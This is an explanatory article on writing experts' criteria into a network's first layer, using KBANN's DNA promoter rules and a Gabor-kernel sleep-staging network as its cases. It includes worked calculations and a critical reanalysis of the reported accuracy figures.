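# Encoding experts' criteria in the first layer of a neural network: methods, evidence and limits for transparency

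## How expert criteria can be written into a first layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the output agrees with examples that people have labelled. In most networks the weights start out random, and after training it is hard to tell from them what the network responds to. Some designers therefore restrict the first layer, which receives the raw recording, image or DNA sequence, to patterns that specialists already use, such as the brain-wave shapes by which technicians score sleep, the frequency bands of speech, or the short DNA patterns (motifs) that regulatory proteins recognise. They hope a specialist can then open the trained network and check what it has learned.

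### What a convolutional layer computes

Nearly all such first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of kernels, each a short pattern of weights, and slides every kernel along the input one step at a time. At each step it multiplies each weight by the input value underneath and adds the products. For a kernel with weights w₁ to w_K and a signal x, the score at position t is

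s(t) = w₁·x(t) + w₂·x(t+1) + … + w_K·x(t+K−1)

Take the signal 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and the kernel (−1, 2, −1):

| Stretch of signal | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0 + 2 − 3 | −1 |
| 1, 3, 1 | −1 + 6 − 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 0 | −3 + 2 − 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | −1 + 0 − 2 | −3 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0 + 4 − 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | −2 + 4 − 2 | 0 |

The score is highest at the narrow peak, which has the same shape as the kernel. It is 0 on the flat stretch at the end, although the values there add up to more. But the score also depends on the size of the values. The stretch 10, 20, 20 would score 10 even though it is a step and not a peak, so a high score can come from either a good match or a strong signal.

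Each position in a DNA sequence supplies four input values, one per letter. The value is 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The kernel is a table with four weights per position, and the score is the sum of the weights for the letters that occur. Biologists already write motifs in almost this form, as position weight matrices, which give the preference for each letter at each position.

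Only the first layer's kernels can be compared directly with the raw input. They multiply voltages, sound pressures or letters, so a person can draw them on the same axes as the recording and compare them with a textbook waveform. A second-layer kernel multiplies the first layer's scores. Most networks first replace negative scores with zero, so in the example the second layer receives 0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0. A second-layer kernel (1, 0, 0, 1) would give 6 where a peak comes three samples before a step, but a reader can't recognize a peak or a step in those four weights without knowing what the first layer detects. In a network with 32 first-layer kernels, a second-layer kernel three steps wide has 96 such weights.

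A second-layer kernel has no single equivalent raw pattern, because the zeroing step discards a different part of the scores for each input. If both layers only multiplied and added, multiplying them together would give such a pattern.

### Degrees of constraint

The strictest option is a fixed kernel, whose weights are all set by the designer in advance and do not change during training. Training determines only how the later layers combine the kernels' scores. The scattering transform, which analyses sound with preset wavelets, works this way, as do some DNA networks that use a database of known motifs. A fixed kernel keeps the meaning the experts gave it, but the first layer cannot learn patterns they missed.

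A parametric kernel comes from a formula, and training sets only the few numbers in it. A Gabor function, for instance, is a wave inside a bell-shaped envelope, described by its frequency, width and position. A sinc kernel passes one frequency band and has two parameters, the lower and upper cut-off. By comparison, a free kernel, in which training may set every weight, has 4,400 weights if it spans a tenth of a second at 44,000 samples per second. In *Learnable filter-banks for CNN-based audio applications*, Peic Tukuljac, Ricaud and colleagues place parametric kernels halfway between fixed and free ones. They argue that free kernels are the most versatile but require more computation and are more prone to overfitting, that is, to fitting accidents of the training examples.

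Choosing a formula means making an assumption about the signal, which may be wrong. Peic Tukuljac and colleagues tested different families of formulas in the same small network for recognising spoken digits. Gammatone kernels, which come from models of human hearing, gave 98.0% accuracy, sinc kernels gave 97.2%, and wavelets with scale as their only parameter gave 89.9%. All three are easy to describe, so a first layer can be easy to describe and still work poorly for the task.

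Expert patterns can also serve only as a starting point. The designer copies them into the kernels, and training may then change every weight. The finished kernels may or may not still resemble the expert's patterns, and the only way to find out is to compare the weights before and after training.

A penalty can hold such kernels near their origin. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give one for networks that start from biologists' rules. It adds to the training error the quantity

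λ · Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

where w₀ is a weight's starting value and λ sets the strength. Leaving λ aside, a weight that drifts by 0.1 costs about 0.01, one that drifts by 3 costs 0.9, and one that drifts by 10 costs 0.99. The penalty thus resists the first large departure and hardly resists going further, which favours a few big corrections over many middling ones. Training still determines every weight, but it has to gain accuracy to pay for each change. Towell and Shavlik expected the penalty to make trained networks easier to interpret, but left it out of their experiments.

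Design choices can also limit which patterns are useful for a free kernel to learn, while leaving training to choose among them. If the next layer keeps only the highest score over a long stretch of DNA, deeper layers lose the exact positions they would need to assemble a motif from fragments, which pushes the first layer to learn whole motifs. The weights can also be constrained to sum to zero, as in (−1, 2, −1), so that the kernel scores zero on every flat stretch of input, whatever else training does to it.

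### Readable, matching, relied upon

People who call a first layer "interpretable" may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A kernel is *readable* if a person can describe its shape or parameters in the terms of the field, as in "a 10 Hz wave lasting about a second". The evidence for readability is a plot or table of the kernel, preferably with matching descriptions from several specialists working independently. A parametric kernel is readable almost by construction, because its formula can produce only describable shapes. Its readability therefore doesn't show that learning succeeded, since a Gabor kernel with a random frequency is just as readable before training.

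A *match* is a measured similarity between a learned kernel and a pattern that experts already use. To show a match, a researcher needs a reference collection, a similarity measure and a baseline from random or untrained kernels. The baseline is necessary because almost any kernel will resemble something in a large enough collection. If the kernels began as copies of expert patterns, a close match after training may only mean that they barely changed.

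*Reliance* is the degree to which the network's output changes when someone alters or removes a kernel's signal. Testing it requires an intervention, because later layers may not use a kernel's signal even if its waveform is well formed. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of the system and measuring the change. The change should also be in the direction an expert would expect. Removing a kernel for sleep spindles, which are short bursts of fast brain waves, should lower the score for the sleep stage they mark and leave most other scores unchanged. A null result is harder to interpret, because a near-identical kernel may supply the same signal.

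Instead of building a readable network, a designer can train an unconstrained one and explain it afterwards. Niknazar and Mednick (2022), whose own network has brain-wave kernels, describe two kinds of explanatory method in *A multi-level interpretable sleep stage scoring system by infusing experts' knowledge*. Some highlight the parts of a particular input to which the output is most sensitive, and others try to depict what the network has learned in general. Both produce an explanation that is separate from the network and may misdescribe it. A first-layer kernel avoids that risk because the network multiplies its input by the kernel itself. Niknazar and Mednick add that most after-the-fact methods came from image classification, where there is often no exact account of how people decide, whereas sleep scorers follow a written manual that a designer can build in. However, the kernels make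 only the first layer readable. The layers above it form an ordinary network, and testing whether that network relies on a kernel takes the same after-the-fact experiments as it would anywhere else.

### Knowledge-based networks of the 1990s

More than thirty years ago, researchers were already writing expert knowledge into neural networks and finding it hard to read back. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin built KBANN, a system that turned if-then rules into a network. Their best-known test concerned promoters, the stretches of bacterial DNA just before a gene where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds. A colleague, Michiel Noordewier, drew the rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter had to have both a "contact" and a "conformation". The contact consisted of one pattern about 35 letters before the gene and another about 10 letters before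 it. The conformation was a set of patterns meant to capture the twist of the helix.

KBANN turned each conclusion in the rules into a unit and each condition into a weighted link. For a rule with P conditions that must all hold, Towell and Shavlik gave every link a weight ω, usually 4, and the unit a threshold of (P − ½)ω. A condition that must not hold got a weight of −ω. The unit's activation was 1/(1 + e^−(sum − threshold)), which lies between 0 and 1. One rule requires the letters TATAAT starting 14 positions before the gene, which makes six conditions and a threshold of 22. Six correct letters give a sum of 24 and an activation of 0.88, while five give a sum of 20 and an activation of 0.12. The unit works like a convolutional kernel applied at one fixed position instead of sliding along the sequence. KBANN then added links with weights near zero to the rest of the input, so that training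 could use letters that the rules had left out.

Before training the rules were useless as a classifier. The data set had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and the rules recognised none of the promoters. They demanded every letter of patterns that list only the commonest letter at each position, and real promoters nearly always deviate somewhere. Training changed that. The archive entry for the data, Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1987), lists error counts and refers for details to Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990), *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The learning methods each trained on 105 sequences and classified the one left out, 106 times over. O'Neill's method, which a biologist had refined by hand, involved no training:

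| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Standard neural network | 8 |
| O'Neill's method from the biological literature | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 |
| ID3 decision tree | 19 |

The gap between the two networks is only four sequences, but other experiments by Towell and Shavlik make the benefit of the rules clearer. KBANN needed only about 15 training sequences to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while a standard network needed more than 50. A network with KBANN's wiring but random starting weights did worse than KBANN, so the wiring alone did not explain KBANN's advantage. On a second DNA task with far more data, the standard network's final error rate was about two percentage points lower than KBANN's, perhaps because the rules were imperfect and KBANN stayed close to them.

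In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega dropped the conformation rules and let each remaining pattern miss two of its letters. With no training, the loosened rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, and the best settings in an exhaustive search reached 103. Ortega found those settings using the whole data set, which inflates their accuracy. But when a program chose a single number of permitted misses from 85 sequences and was tested on 21 new ones, it averaged 92.5%, the same as KBANN after training on 80 sequences. On this task, then, a network with thousands of weights did little better than rules with one well-chosen integer, so its accuracy is weak evidence that training discovered any new biology.

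Training also made the network hard to read. In their list of limitations, Towell and Shavlik wrote that "the concepts KBANN learns are incomprehensible to humans." In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) explain that training turns the simple logic of the rules into less intuitive weighted sums. For example, a unit that initially encoded the sequence TATAAT had dozens of altered links after training.

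Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, devised a way to extract rules from a network after training. The method groups links of similar weight, gives the links in each group their average weight, and deletes groups that never change whether a unit is on or off. It then readjusts the thresholds and writes what remains as rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Suppose a unit with a threshold of 10.9 has three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. Two strong links total 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, but one strong link and all four weak ones total only 10.5. The weak links therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least two of these three conditions". The method assumes that each unit is nearly on or nearly off, and that training has not changed what the unit represents. Towell and Shavlik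 found that meanings were "usually" stable, but named large shifts as a limitation.

The extracted rules were readable up to a point. One original rule required all six letters of CTTGAC, while an extracted rule required any three of five named letters in the same region. Other rules remained weighted sums. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik called these sums "somewhat murky" but far clearer than the 3,000 links behind them, and could rewrite them in a form much like the weight matrices biologists use. The conformation rules were readable and came directly from the literature, but the trained network did not rely on them, and none remained after extraction. Ortega notes that their biological support was very weak, and another rule-learning system had also discarded them.

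The extracted rules agreed with the network much less often when it made mistakes, which is when an explanation would have been most useful. Towell and Shavlik found that the rules gave the same answer as the network on 98% of the promoter sequences it classified correctly, but on only 10% of those it got wrong. On the second DNA task, the figures were 95% and 31%. A biologist who consulted the rules to learn why the network had made a mistake would usually have found reasons for a different answer.

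## A sleep-staging network with brain-wave kernels: design and accuracy

Sleep laboratories record a person's brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone overnight. A trained scorer then divides the recording into 30-second sleep epochs and assigns each one a sleep stage. Doctors use the resulting chart to diagnose sleep disorders, and researchers use it to study how sleep affects memory and health.

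Niknazar and Mednick gave a neural network a first layer of kernels shaped like the waves that scorers look for. They posted the work as a preprint in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. Their network agreed with human scorers more often than nearly all the earlier systems they compared it with did. Part of that lead comes from how much daytime wakefulness they left in the recordings. Similar kernels did not make a later network more accurate.

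### How people score sleep

Allan Rechtschaffen and Anthony Kales edited the first standard scoring manual in 1968. It divides the night into wakefulness, four stages from light to deep sleep (S1 to S4), and REM sleep, in which the eyes move rapidly. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) issued a revised manual in 2007. Current practice merges the two deepest stages, which leaves five:

| Stage | Main signs |
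|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha waves (8–13 Hz) |
| N1, light sleep | Slow rolling eye movements |
| N2 | Spindles, and K-complexes (single large waves that swing both up and down) |
| N3, deep sleep | Slow waves of about 1 Hz |
| REM | Rapid eye movements and theta waves (3–7 Hz) |

The 30-second epoch has no basis in physiology. Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2026), in *AnySleep*, trace it to the days when scorers marked paper strips by hand. Scorers also take the surrounding epochs into account. For example, Supratak, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSleepNet*, cite the AASM manual's rule that once a person has entered N2, the scorer keeps marking N2 through stretches of weak, mixed-frequency activity, even if they contain no spindle or K-complex.

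Two scorers often disagree. Niknazar and Mednick cite a comparison in which scorers agreed on 80.6% of sleep epochs under the 1968 manual and 82.0% under the AASM manual. In another comparison, agreement among about 2,500 experienced scorers averaged 82.6%. Muto and Berthomier (2023), in *Looking for a balance between visual and automatic sleep scoring*, give a range of 65–85% and argue that it makes no sense to demand 100% agreement from an algorithm.

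Raw agreement can mislead, because two scorers who both wrote "wake" most of the time would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first comparison that Niknazar and Mednick cite, kappa was 0.68 under the older manual and 0.76 under the newer one.

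Neural networks reach similar levels of agreement, but many clinicians distrust them. Muto and Berthomier object that experts have no direct access to the physiological meaning of the criteria a network has learned. Kernels shaped like known waveforms are meant to provide some of that access.

### The Gabor layer

The network receives one brain-wave channel, from electrodes on the forehead and the top of the head, and one eye-movement channel. Each has 100 samples per second. A human scorer sees more channels, because the AASM recommends brain-wave electrodes at three or more positions, plus eye and muscle channels.

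The first layer has 32 kernels for the brain waves and 8 for the eye movements. Each kernel is two seconds long, and a Gabor function generates its weights:

G(t) = e^(−π(t − u)² / |σ|) · cos(2πft), for t from −1 to 1 second

The cosine is a wave of frequency f. The exponential is a bell-shaped envelope that peaks at time u, and σ sets how quickly it fades. Niknazar and Mednick call σ the standard deviation, but the formula divides by |σ| rather than its square, so the actual standard deviation is √(|σ|/2π). The envelope falls to half its height about 0.47·√|σ| seconds from the peak.

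With f at 15 Hz and σ at 0.25, the envelope stays above half its height for 0.47 seconds. Seven cycles fit in that time, so the kernel looks like a short spindle. With f at 1 Hz and σ at 2, the envelope stays above half its height for 1.3 seconds, long enough for just over one cycle, so the kernel looks like a slow wave.

The parameter u also changes the kernel's shape. The cosine always has a crest at t = 0, so moving the envelope puts a different part of the wave under the envelope's peak. For a 1 Hz kernel with u = 0, that part is a crest. With u = 0.25, it is a zero crossing, with a crest before it and a trough after it. This shape is closer to a K-complex, although a single cosine cannot reproduce the K-complex's sharp first half and slower second half.

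Training adjusts three numbers for each kernel, u, σ and f, while a free kernel of the same length would have 200 weights. The first layer has 120 trainable numbers in total, compared with 8,000 for a layer of free kernels.

Before applying the kernels, the network rescales the signal to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This makes the scores from different people easier to compare. But it discards the absolute voltage, and the scoring manuals define some waveforms by amplitude as well as frequency.

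### From kernel scores to a sleep stage

Each of the 40 kernels produces one score for each position in the sleep epoch. The network sets negative scores to zero and passes the scores to a mixing layer. At every time point, this layer forms 256 different weighted sums of the 40 scores, so later layers work with combinations of the kernels' scores.

Five more convolutional layers follow, with 64, 128, 128, 256 and 256 kernels, all free and three steps wide. After each layer, the network keeps only the highest of every three neighbouring values, which shortens the series from nearly 3,000 points to about ten over the five layers. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, then reduce the result to five numbers, one per sleep stage. Going by these sizes, the layers above the Gabor kernels contain more than a million weights.

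A second, much smaller network imitates the scorers' use of context. Its input is the five stage scores for each of nine sleep epochs (the current one, the four before it and the four after it), which together cover four and a half minutes. It has two LSTM layers, one running forwards in time and the other backwards, which process the sequence step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps. The network never receives the recording, so it can apply a rule such as "stay in N2" but cannot detect a spindle that the first network missed.

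Niknazar and Mednick trained the first network alone and then trained the second on its outputs. They drew training examples so that all five stages were equally likely. Otherwise the network could have done well by favouring wakefulness, which is by far the most common label in their data.

The second network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 90.1% and kappa from 0.72 to 0.81 on people whose recordings were not in the training data. Most of its changes removed isolated errors. When it changed a label from REM to wake, the new label was right 99% of the time. It was much less reliable when it changed a label from wake to light sleep (N1), and 80% of those changes replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

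### Accuracy on each data split

Niknazar and Mednick used two public collections of sleep recordings. Sleep-EDF Expanded has 153 recordings from 78 healthy people aged 25 to 101, most of whom contributed two. DREAMS has 20, also from healthy people.

| Recordings | Tested on | Signals | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF Expanded | New nights, with the same people in training | Brain and eye | 92.3% | 0.85 |
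| Sleep-EDF Expanded | New people | Brain and eye | 90.1% | 0.81 |
| 20 from Sleep-EDF | Each recording in turn | Brain and eye | 93.9% | 0.88 |
| 20 from Sleep-EDF | Each recording in turn | Brain only | 92.7% | 0.85 |
| DREAMS | Each recording in turn | Brain and eye | 88.1% | 0.84 |
| DREAMS | Each recording in turn | Brain only | 86.7% | 0.82 |

The test on new people is the closest to clinical use, since a clinic rarely has scored nights from a new patient. Accuracy is about two percentage points lower than in the test on new nights, presumably because there the network can learn the peculiarities of people's brain waves from their other nights. Leaving out the eye channel lowers accuracy by just over one point.

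Human scorers agree least on stage N1, and automatic systems usually miss about half of it. Niknazar and Mednick's network found 84% of N1 in new people, but only 43% of the sleep epochs it labelled N1 were N1. *DeepSleepNet-Lite* (Fiorillo, Favaro and Faraci, 2021), which used free kernels and a single brain channel, found 48%. Sampling the stages equally makes a network more likely to choose N1, but Fiorillo and colleagues also balanced their stages, so this cannot fully explain the difference. The eye channel cannot fully explain it either, because removing it only lowered the share of N1 found in the 20 Sleep-EDF recordings from 89% to 85%.

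Several of these results exceed the agreement between human scorers, but this does not mean the network scores sleep better than a person. Each Sleep-EDF recording has labels from one expert, so a network trained and tested on the collection can learn its scorers' habits, which an outside scorer would not share.

### How long wake periods affect the comparison

Niknazar and Mednick list thirteen results by other groups on Sleep-EDF, with accuracies from 78.9% to 89.1%, and report 90.1% to 93.9% for their own. But the Sleep-EDF recordings last most of a day and a night, and studies differ in how much of the day they keep. Daytime wakefulness is easy to recognise, so keeping more of it raises the accuracy of any reasonable system.

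Niknazar and Mednick's test sets contain about 2,700 epochs per recording, or 22.6 hours, which shows that they kept nearly all of each recording. Wakefulness makes up 69% of these epochs, so a program that always answered "wake" would be 69% accurate.

Other groups usually trim the recordings first. For DeepSleepNet, one of the compared systems, Supratak and colleagues kept only 30 minutes of wakefulness on either side of the sleep period, so wakefulness made up 19% of what remained. Fiorillo and colleagues report that SleepEEGNet, also in the comparison, used the same kind of trimming. *WaveSleepNet* (2024) describes a 30-minute margin as the common setting.

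It is possible to estimate what trimming would do to the 90.1%. Neither Niknazar and Mednick nor Fiorillo and colleagues made the following calculation, but it needs only their published figures. It takes the network's recall for each stage, that is, the percentage of that stage it labelled correctly, and weights it by how common the stage is. Fiorillo and colleagues counted the stages in trimmed recordings of the same 78 people:

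| Stage | Recall | Share of full recordings | Adds to accuracy | Share of trimmed recordings | Adds to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 93.15% | 68.7% | 64.0 | 33.7% | 31.4 |
| N1 | 84.17% | 5.2% | 4.4 | 11.0% | 9.3 |
| N2 | 76.42% | 16.6% | 12.7 | 35.4% | 27.0 |
| N3 | 97.32% | 3.2% | 3.1 | 6.7% | 6.5 |
| REM | 93.71% | 6.3% | 5.9 | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| Total | | 100% | **90.1** | 100% | **86.6** |

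With its ability to recognise each stage unchanged, the network would thus score about 86.6%. Most of the loss comes from N2, the stage it recognises least well, which makes up a sixth of the full recordings and over a third of the trimmed ones. The exact mix of stages has little effect on this estimate. Trimmed subsets with 20 to 25 people have only 20–23% wakefulness, because the amount varies between people, but the stage shares of a 20-person subset with about 22% wakefulness still give 86.4%.

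This estimate assumes that recall stays the same within each stage, which is probably generous for wakefulness. Trimming removes the hours when people walk about and keeps the minutes when they lie in bed with their eyes closed, which look more like light sleep. However, a network trained on trimmed recordings might learn to handle these difficult cases, because they would make up more of its training data.

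Kappa hardly changes. In the full recordings, the expected chance agreement is 0.475, because the scorer and the network both label about two thirds of the time as wake. Kappa is then (0.901 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) = 0.81. With the trimmed mix, chance agreement falls to 0.25 and kappa is 0.82. Kappa is therefore better for comparing studies that trimmed differently, and by that measure the network still does well. Fiorillo and colleagues reached 80.3% and a kappa of 0.73 on the trimmed recordings of all 78 people. Among the earlier Sleep-EDF results that Niknazar and Mednick list, only one has a kappa above 0.81, and they object that the study behind it did not keep training and test recordings separate.

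The 93.9% accuracy on 20 recordings likewise falls to about 89.5% when recalculated with the stage shares that Fiorillo and colleagues give for the trimmed 20-person version of Sleep-EDF. That is still higher than DeepSleepNet's 82.0% and Fiorillo and colleagues' 84.0%. The results on DREAMS, where less than a fifth of the recording is wakefulness, also suggest a real but smaller lead. With the brain channel alone, Niknazar and Mednick's network reaches 86.7%, compared with 85.8% for one of the earlier systems.

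Free kernels can reach a similar level with enough data. AnySleep, which Grieger and colleagues trained on about 18,000 recordings from 13 collections, has no expert-designed kernels. Its macro F1, an average over the five stages that reflects both missed epochs and false alarms, was 0.81 on held-out Sleep-EDF recordings. Niknazar and Mednick's network also scored 0.81 on new people, after training on only 120 recordings. The two test sets may differ in their mix of stages, so the comparison is rough.

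### Free kernels against Gabor kernels

These systems differ in many ways besides the first layer, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Niknazar and Mednick therefore ran an ablation in which they replaced the Gabor kernels with free kernels of the same length, kept the other layers, and retrained the network on the 20 Sleep-EDF recordings. Accuracy fell from about 94% to 84% and kappa from 0.88 to 0.77. The free version learned faster at first but began to overfit after about 30,000 training steps.

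A difference of ten points would be a strong argument for Gabor kernels, but the accuracy and kappa reported for the free version are hard to reconcile. About 70% of the epochs are wakefulness. If a network misclassifies 16% of all epochs, chance agreement is at least about 0.41, even if every error is wakefulness labelled as the rarest stage. Kappa can then be at most 1 − 0.16/0.59, or 0.73, which is less than the reported 0.77. The reported averages are still possible if the network did very badly on a few recordings and well on the rest. Niknazar and Mednick may also have tested the free version on recordings with less wakefulness. The fair comparison would then be with the reweighted 89.5%, and the gap would be closer to five points than ten.

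The free version also seems weak for a network of its kind. Fiorillo and colleagues used free kernels and one brain channel, and their recalls, reweighted to the wake-heavy mix of the 20 recordings, give an accuracy of about 87%. One reason for the difference may be a lack of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Supratak and colleagues found that free first-layer kernels fitted noise in the recordings without this penalty, and that adding it made the kernels smoother and raised accuracy slightly. Niknazar and Mednick do not mention using it. Gabor kernels are smooth by construction, so part of their advantage in the ablation may come from the free kernels having been trained without weight decay.

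*Lightweight ML-Based Automatic Sleep Staging Framework with Constrained CNN and Mamba* (Wei, Gong and Lv, 2026) reports a second ablation, which had a different result. It uses Niknazar and Mednick's formula in GamSleepNet, a network small enough for portable devices, with about 31,000 trainable numbers and one brain channel as input. The kernels have a fourth parameter, P, which shifts the wave under its envelope by changing the cosine to cos(2πft + P). In the original formula, a slow kernel can only change its phase by moving its envelope towards the edge of the two-second window, where part of it is cut off. With P, the envelope can stay in the middle.

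Wei and colleagues tested four versions on recordings from 40 people, with 23% wakefulness:

| Version | Accuracy | Kappa | N1 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free kernels | 79.65% | 0.730 | 42.4% | 61.8% |
| Gabor kernels | 79.53% | 0.727 | 42.0% | 63.8% |
| Gabor kernels plus a free branch | 84.72% | 0.796 | 27.9% | 78.0% |
| The same, plus a context network | 87.86% | 0.839 | 54.1% | 88.4% |

Replacing free kernels with Gabor kernels changed accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, or about five sleep epochs in a test set of 4,500. The Gabor version detected only 42% of N1 epochs. The kernels' shape alone is therefore unlikely to explain the unusually high N1 figures of Niknazar and Mednick.

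The two experiments differ in ways that could account for the disagreement. Niknazar and Mednick trained on 19 recordings at a time, mostly of wakefulness, while Wei and colleagues trained on roughly twice as much sleep. Constraining the kernels helps most when data are scarce and unconstrained kernels overfit easily. The networks above the kernels differ too. The first two versions of GamSleepNet pass the scores to a simple classifier that uses no context and may be too weak to benefit from better kernels.

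There are also reasons to be careful with Wei and colleagues' numbers. They chose 40 people because the full system did best with that many. With 45 people its accuracy dropped from 87.9% to 74.4%, and it fell further as they added more. Adding five people should not lower accuracy that much if the training procedure is sound, and the drop is larger than any difference in overall accuracy between the four versions. They also tested on a random tenth of the data without making clear whether they drew whole people or single sleep epochs. If they drew epochs, the training data would contain other parts of the same nights, which would inflate the accuracy of every version. Neither ablation settles how much accuracy Gabor kernels add. In both, though, restricting a kernel to three or four parameters barely reduced accuracy, which is enough to justify the kernels for a designer who wants them mainly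 for their readability.

The free branch improved GamSleepNet much more than the Gabor kernels did. Wei and colleagues added it because they found that Gabor functions alone could fit brain waves only to a limited extent. The branch processes the same signal with unconstrained weights, and the network adds its output to the Gabor scores before the next layer. Adding the branch raised accuracy by five points and REM detection by fourteen, but lowered N1 detection from 42% to 28%. The context network then raised N1 detection above 42%.

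But the free branch makes the Gabor kernels much less useful as an explanation. If the free branch is a convolution, adding its output to a Gabor kernel's score gives the same result as a single kernel whose weights are the sums of the two. For example, if a Gabor kernel begins (0.2, 0.9, 0.2) and a free kernel begins (0.5, −0.9, 0.1), the network behaves as if it had one kernel that begins (0.7, 0, 0.3), without the Gabor kernel's peak. A plot of the Gabor part alone shows a tidy wave with a known frequency, but that wave may be a small part of what the layer detects, or the free part may cancel it. Wei and colleagues show none of the trained kernels and do not measure how much the output depends on each branch.

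An inspector could still add the two parts together and examine the result. Goerttler (2025), in *Retrieving Filter Spectra*, does this kind of analysis for a sleep network with free kernels, using the Fourier transform to find which frequencies each kernel responds to. A frequency spectrum is useful to sleep scorers, who already think in terms of alpha and theta bands. But it describes the kernel less fully than the Gabor parameters do, because without phase information, a short spindle-like burst and a much less regular pattern can have the same spectrum.

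## Whether the sleep network's kernels match what human scorers look for

After training, some of the sleep network's kernels looked like slow waves, theta waves or a spindle. Niknazar and Mednick estimated how much each kernel contributed to each sleep stage, and the estimates mostly agreed with the scoring manuals. They concluded that the network had learned what expert scorers know.

The kernels are readable, as Gabor kernels always are. It is less clear that they match expert concepts, because a Gabor kernel with random parameters often resembles a brain wave too. The evidence that the network relies on them is indirect. It comes from a gradient-based formula, and Niknazar and Mednick did not remove any single kernel to see whether the network's output changed.

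### The impact score

A kernel's score shows how strongly its waveform is present in the recording, but later layers may amplify that score or ignore it. Niknazar and Mednick therefore combine it with the local gradient, which measures how much the network's output for a stage would rise if the kernel's score rose slightly at one moment. With s(t) for the kernel's score at time t and g(t) for the gradient, they calculate

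E(t) = s(t) · g(t) if g(t) is positive, and 0 otherwise

The kernel's impact on a sleep epoch is the sum of E(t)² over all time points. Here is an invented example with three time points:

| Time point | Kernel's score | Gradient for N2 | E(t) | E(t)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Impact | | | | 6.25 |

The kernel's score is highest at the second time point, but a further rise there would count against N2, so this time point adds nothing to the impact. Squaring favours brief, strong effects. One time point with E = 3 adds 9 to the impact, while three time points with E = 1 together add 3.

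Multiplying the score by the gradient makes kernels comparable. Doubling a kernel's weights and halving the next layer's weights would not change the network's behavior. The kernel's scores would double and its gradients would halve, so its impact would stay the same.

Niknazar and Mednick summarise the impacts in two ways. They average each kernel's impact over all sleep epochs of a stage, and they count how often each kernel has the highest impact of all. The two summaries can disagree, as in these three invented N2 epochs:

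| | Slow-wave kernel | Spindle kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on first sleep epoch | 30 | 2 |
| Impact on second sleep epoch | 3 | 4 |
| Impact on third sleep epoch | 3 | 6 |
| Average impact | 12 | 4 |
| Times ranked first | 1 | 2 |

They weight the five stages equally in the overall figures, so the many hours of wakefulness do not dominate. They always use the gradient for the stage the human scorer chose, so when the network outputs a different stage, the impact measures support for the scorer's stage rather than the network's. The impacts also describe only the network that processes one sleep epoch at a time. The context network, which changes some of that network's labels, has no kernels to examine.

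Niknazar and Mednick present the results at four levels of detail. The broadest covers the trained waveforms and their impact on all stages together, and the next covers each stage separately. The third compares the brain-wave kernels with the eye kernels and shows where the context network changed a label. At the finest level, they plot E(t) next to the recording so a scorer can see which moments supported the stage. In one N2 example, the spindle kernel's impact is highest at two spindles, just before second 20 and at about second 23.

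### The kernels one by one

For this analysis, Niknazar and Mednick trained a new network on 135 of the 153 Sleep-EDF recordings and tested it on 15. They chose the test recordings at random, so the training data probably included another night from most of the test sleepers. Accuracy was 92.25%. They describe the 32 brain-wave kernels as follows:

| Kernels | Description | Impact |
|---|---|---|
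| 18 | Slow and delta waves | Highest average overall; ranks first most often, along with kernel 10 |
| 8, 10, 12 | Slow waves | Together with kernel 18, higher in N3 than in N2 |
| 24 | Sleep spindle | Next most often first; average highest in N2, then N3 |
| 4, 23 | Theta waves of about 4 Hz | Higher in REM than in N1, N2 or N3 |
| 25 | Very slow waves, like rolling eyes or body movement | Important in N1 |
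| 2 | High-frequency wave | Falls from wake to N3 |
| 3, 7, 19, 26, 27, 28 | Slow waves, almost the same as 8, 10 and 18 | Little |
| 6, 13, 16, 20, 21 | Poorly optimised | Little |

Most of this fits the scoring manuals. For example, kernel 4, a theta wave, had the highest impact in more than half of all REM sleep epochs. But 11 of the 32 kernels did very little. Five never took on a useful shape, and six were near-copies of other slow-wave kernels.

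According to the 2022 preprint, the spindle kernel had the highest impact in more than half of the N1 sleep epochs, although a scorer who saw a spindle would normally choose N2. "N1" may be a misprint for "N2", since a formula a few lines earlier that should compare N3 with N2 has the label for N3 on both sides. The statement could also be correct. The spindle kernel's average impact is highest in N2 and N3, but a kernel can often rank first in a stage and still have a low average impact there. N1 has few large waves, so a weak response to fast background activity might be enough to rank first. In that case the network would be using its "spindle" kernel in N1 for something other than spindles.

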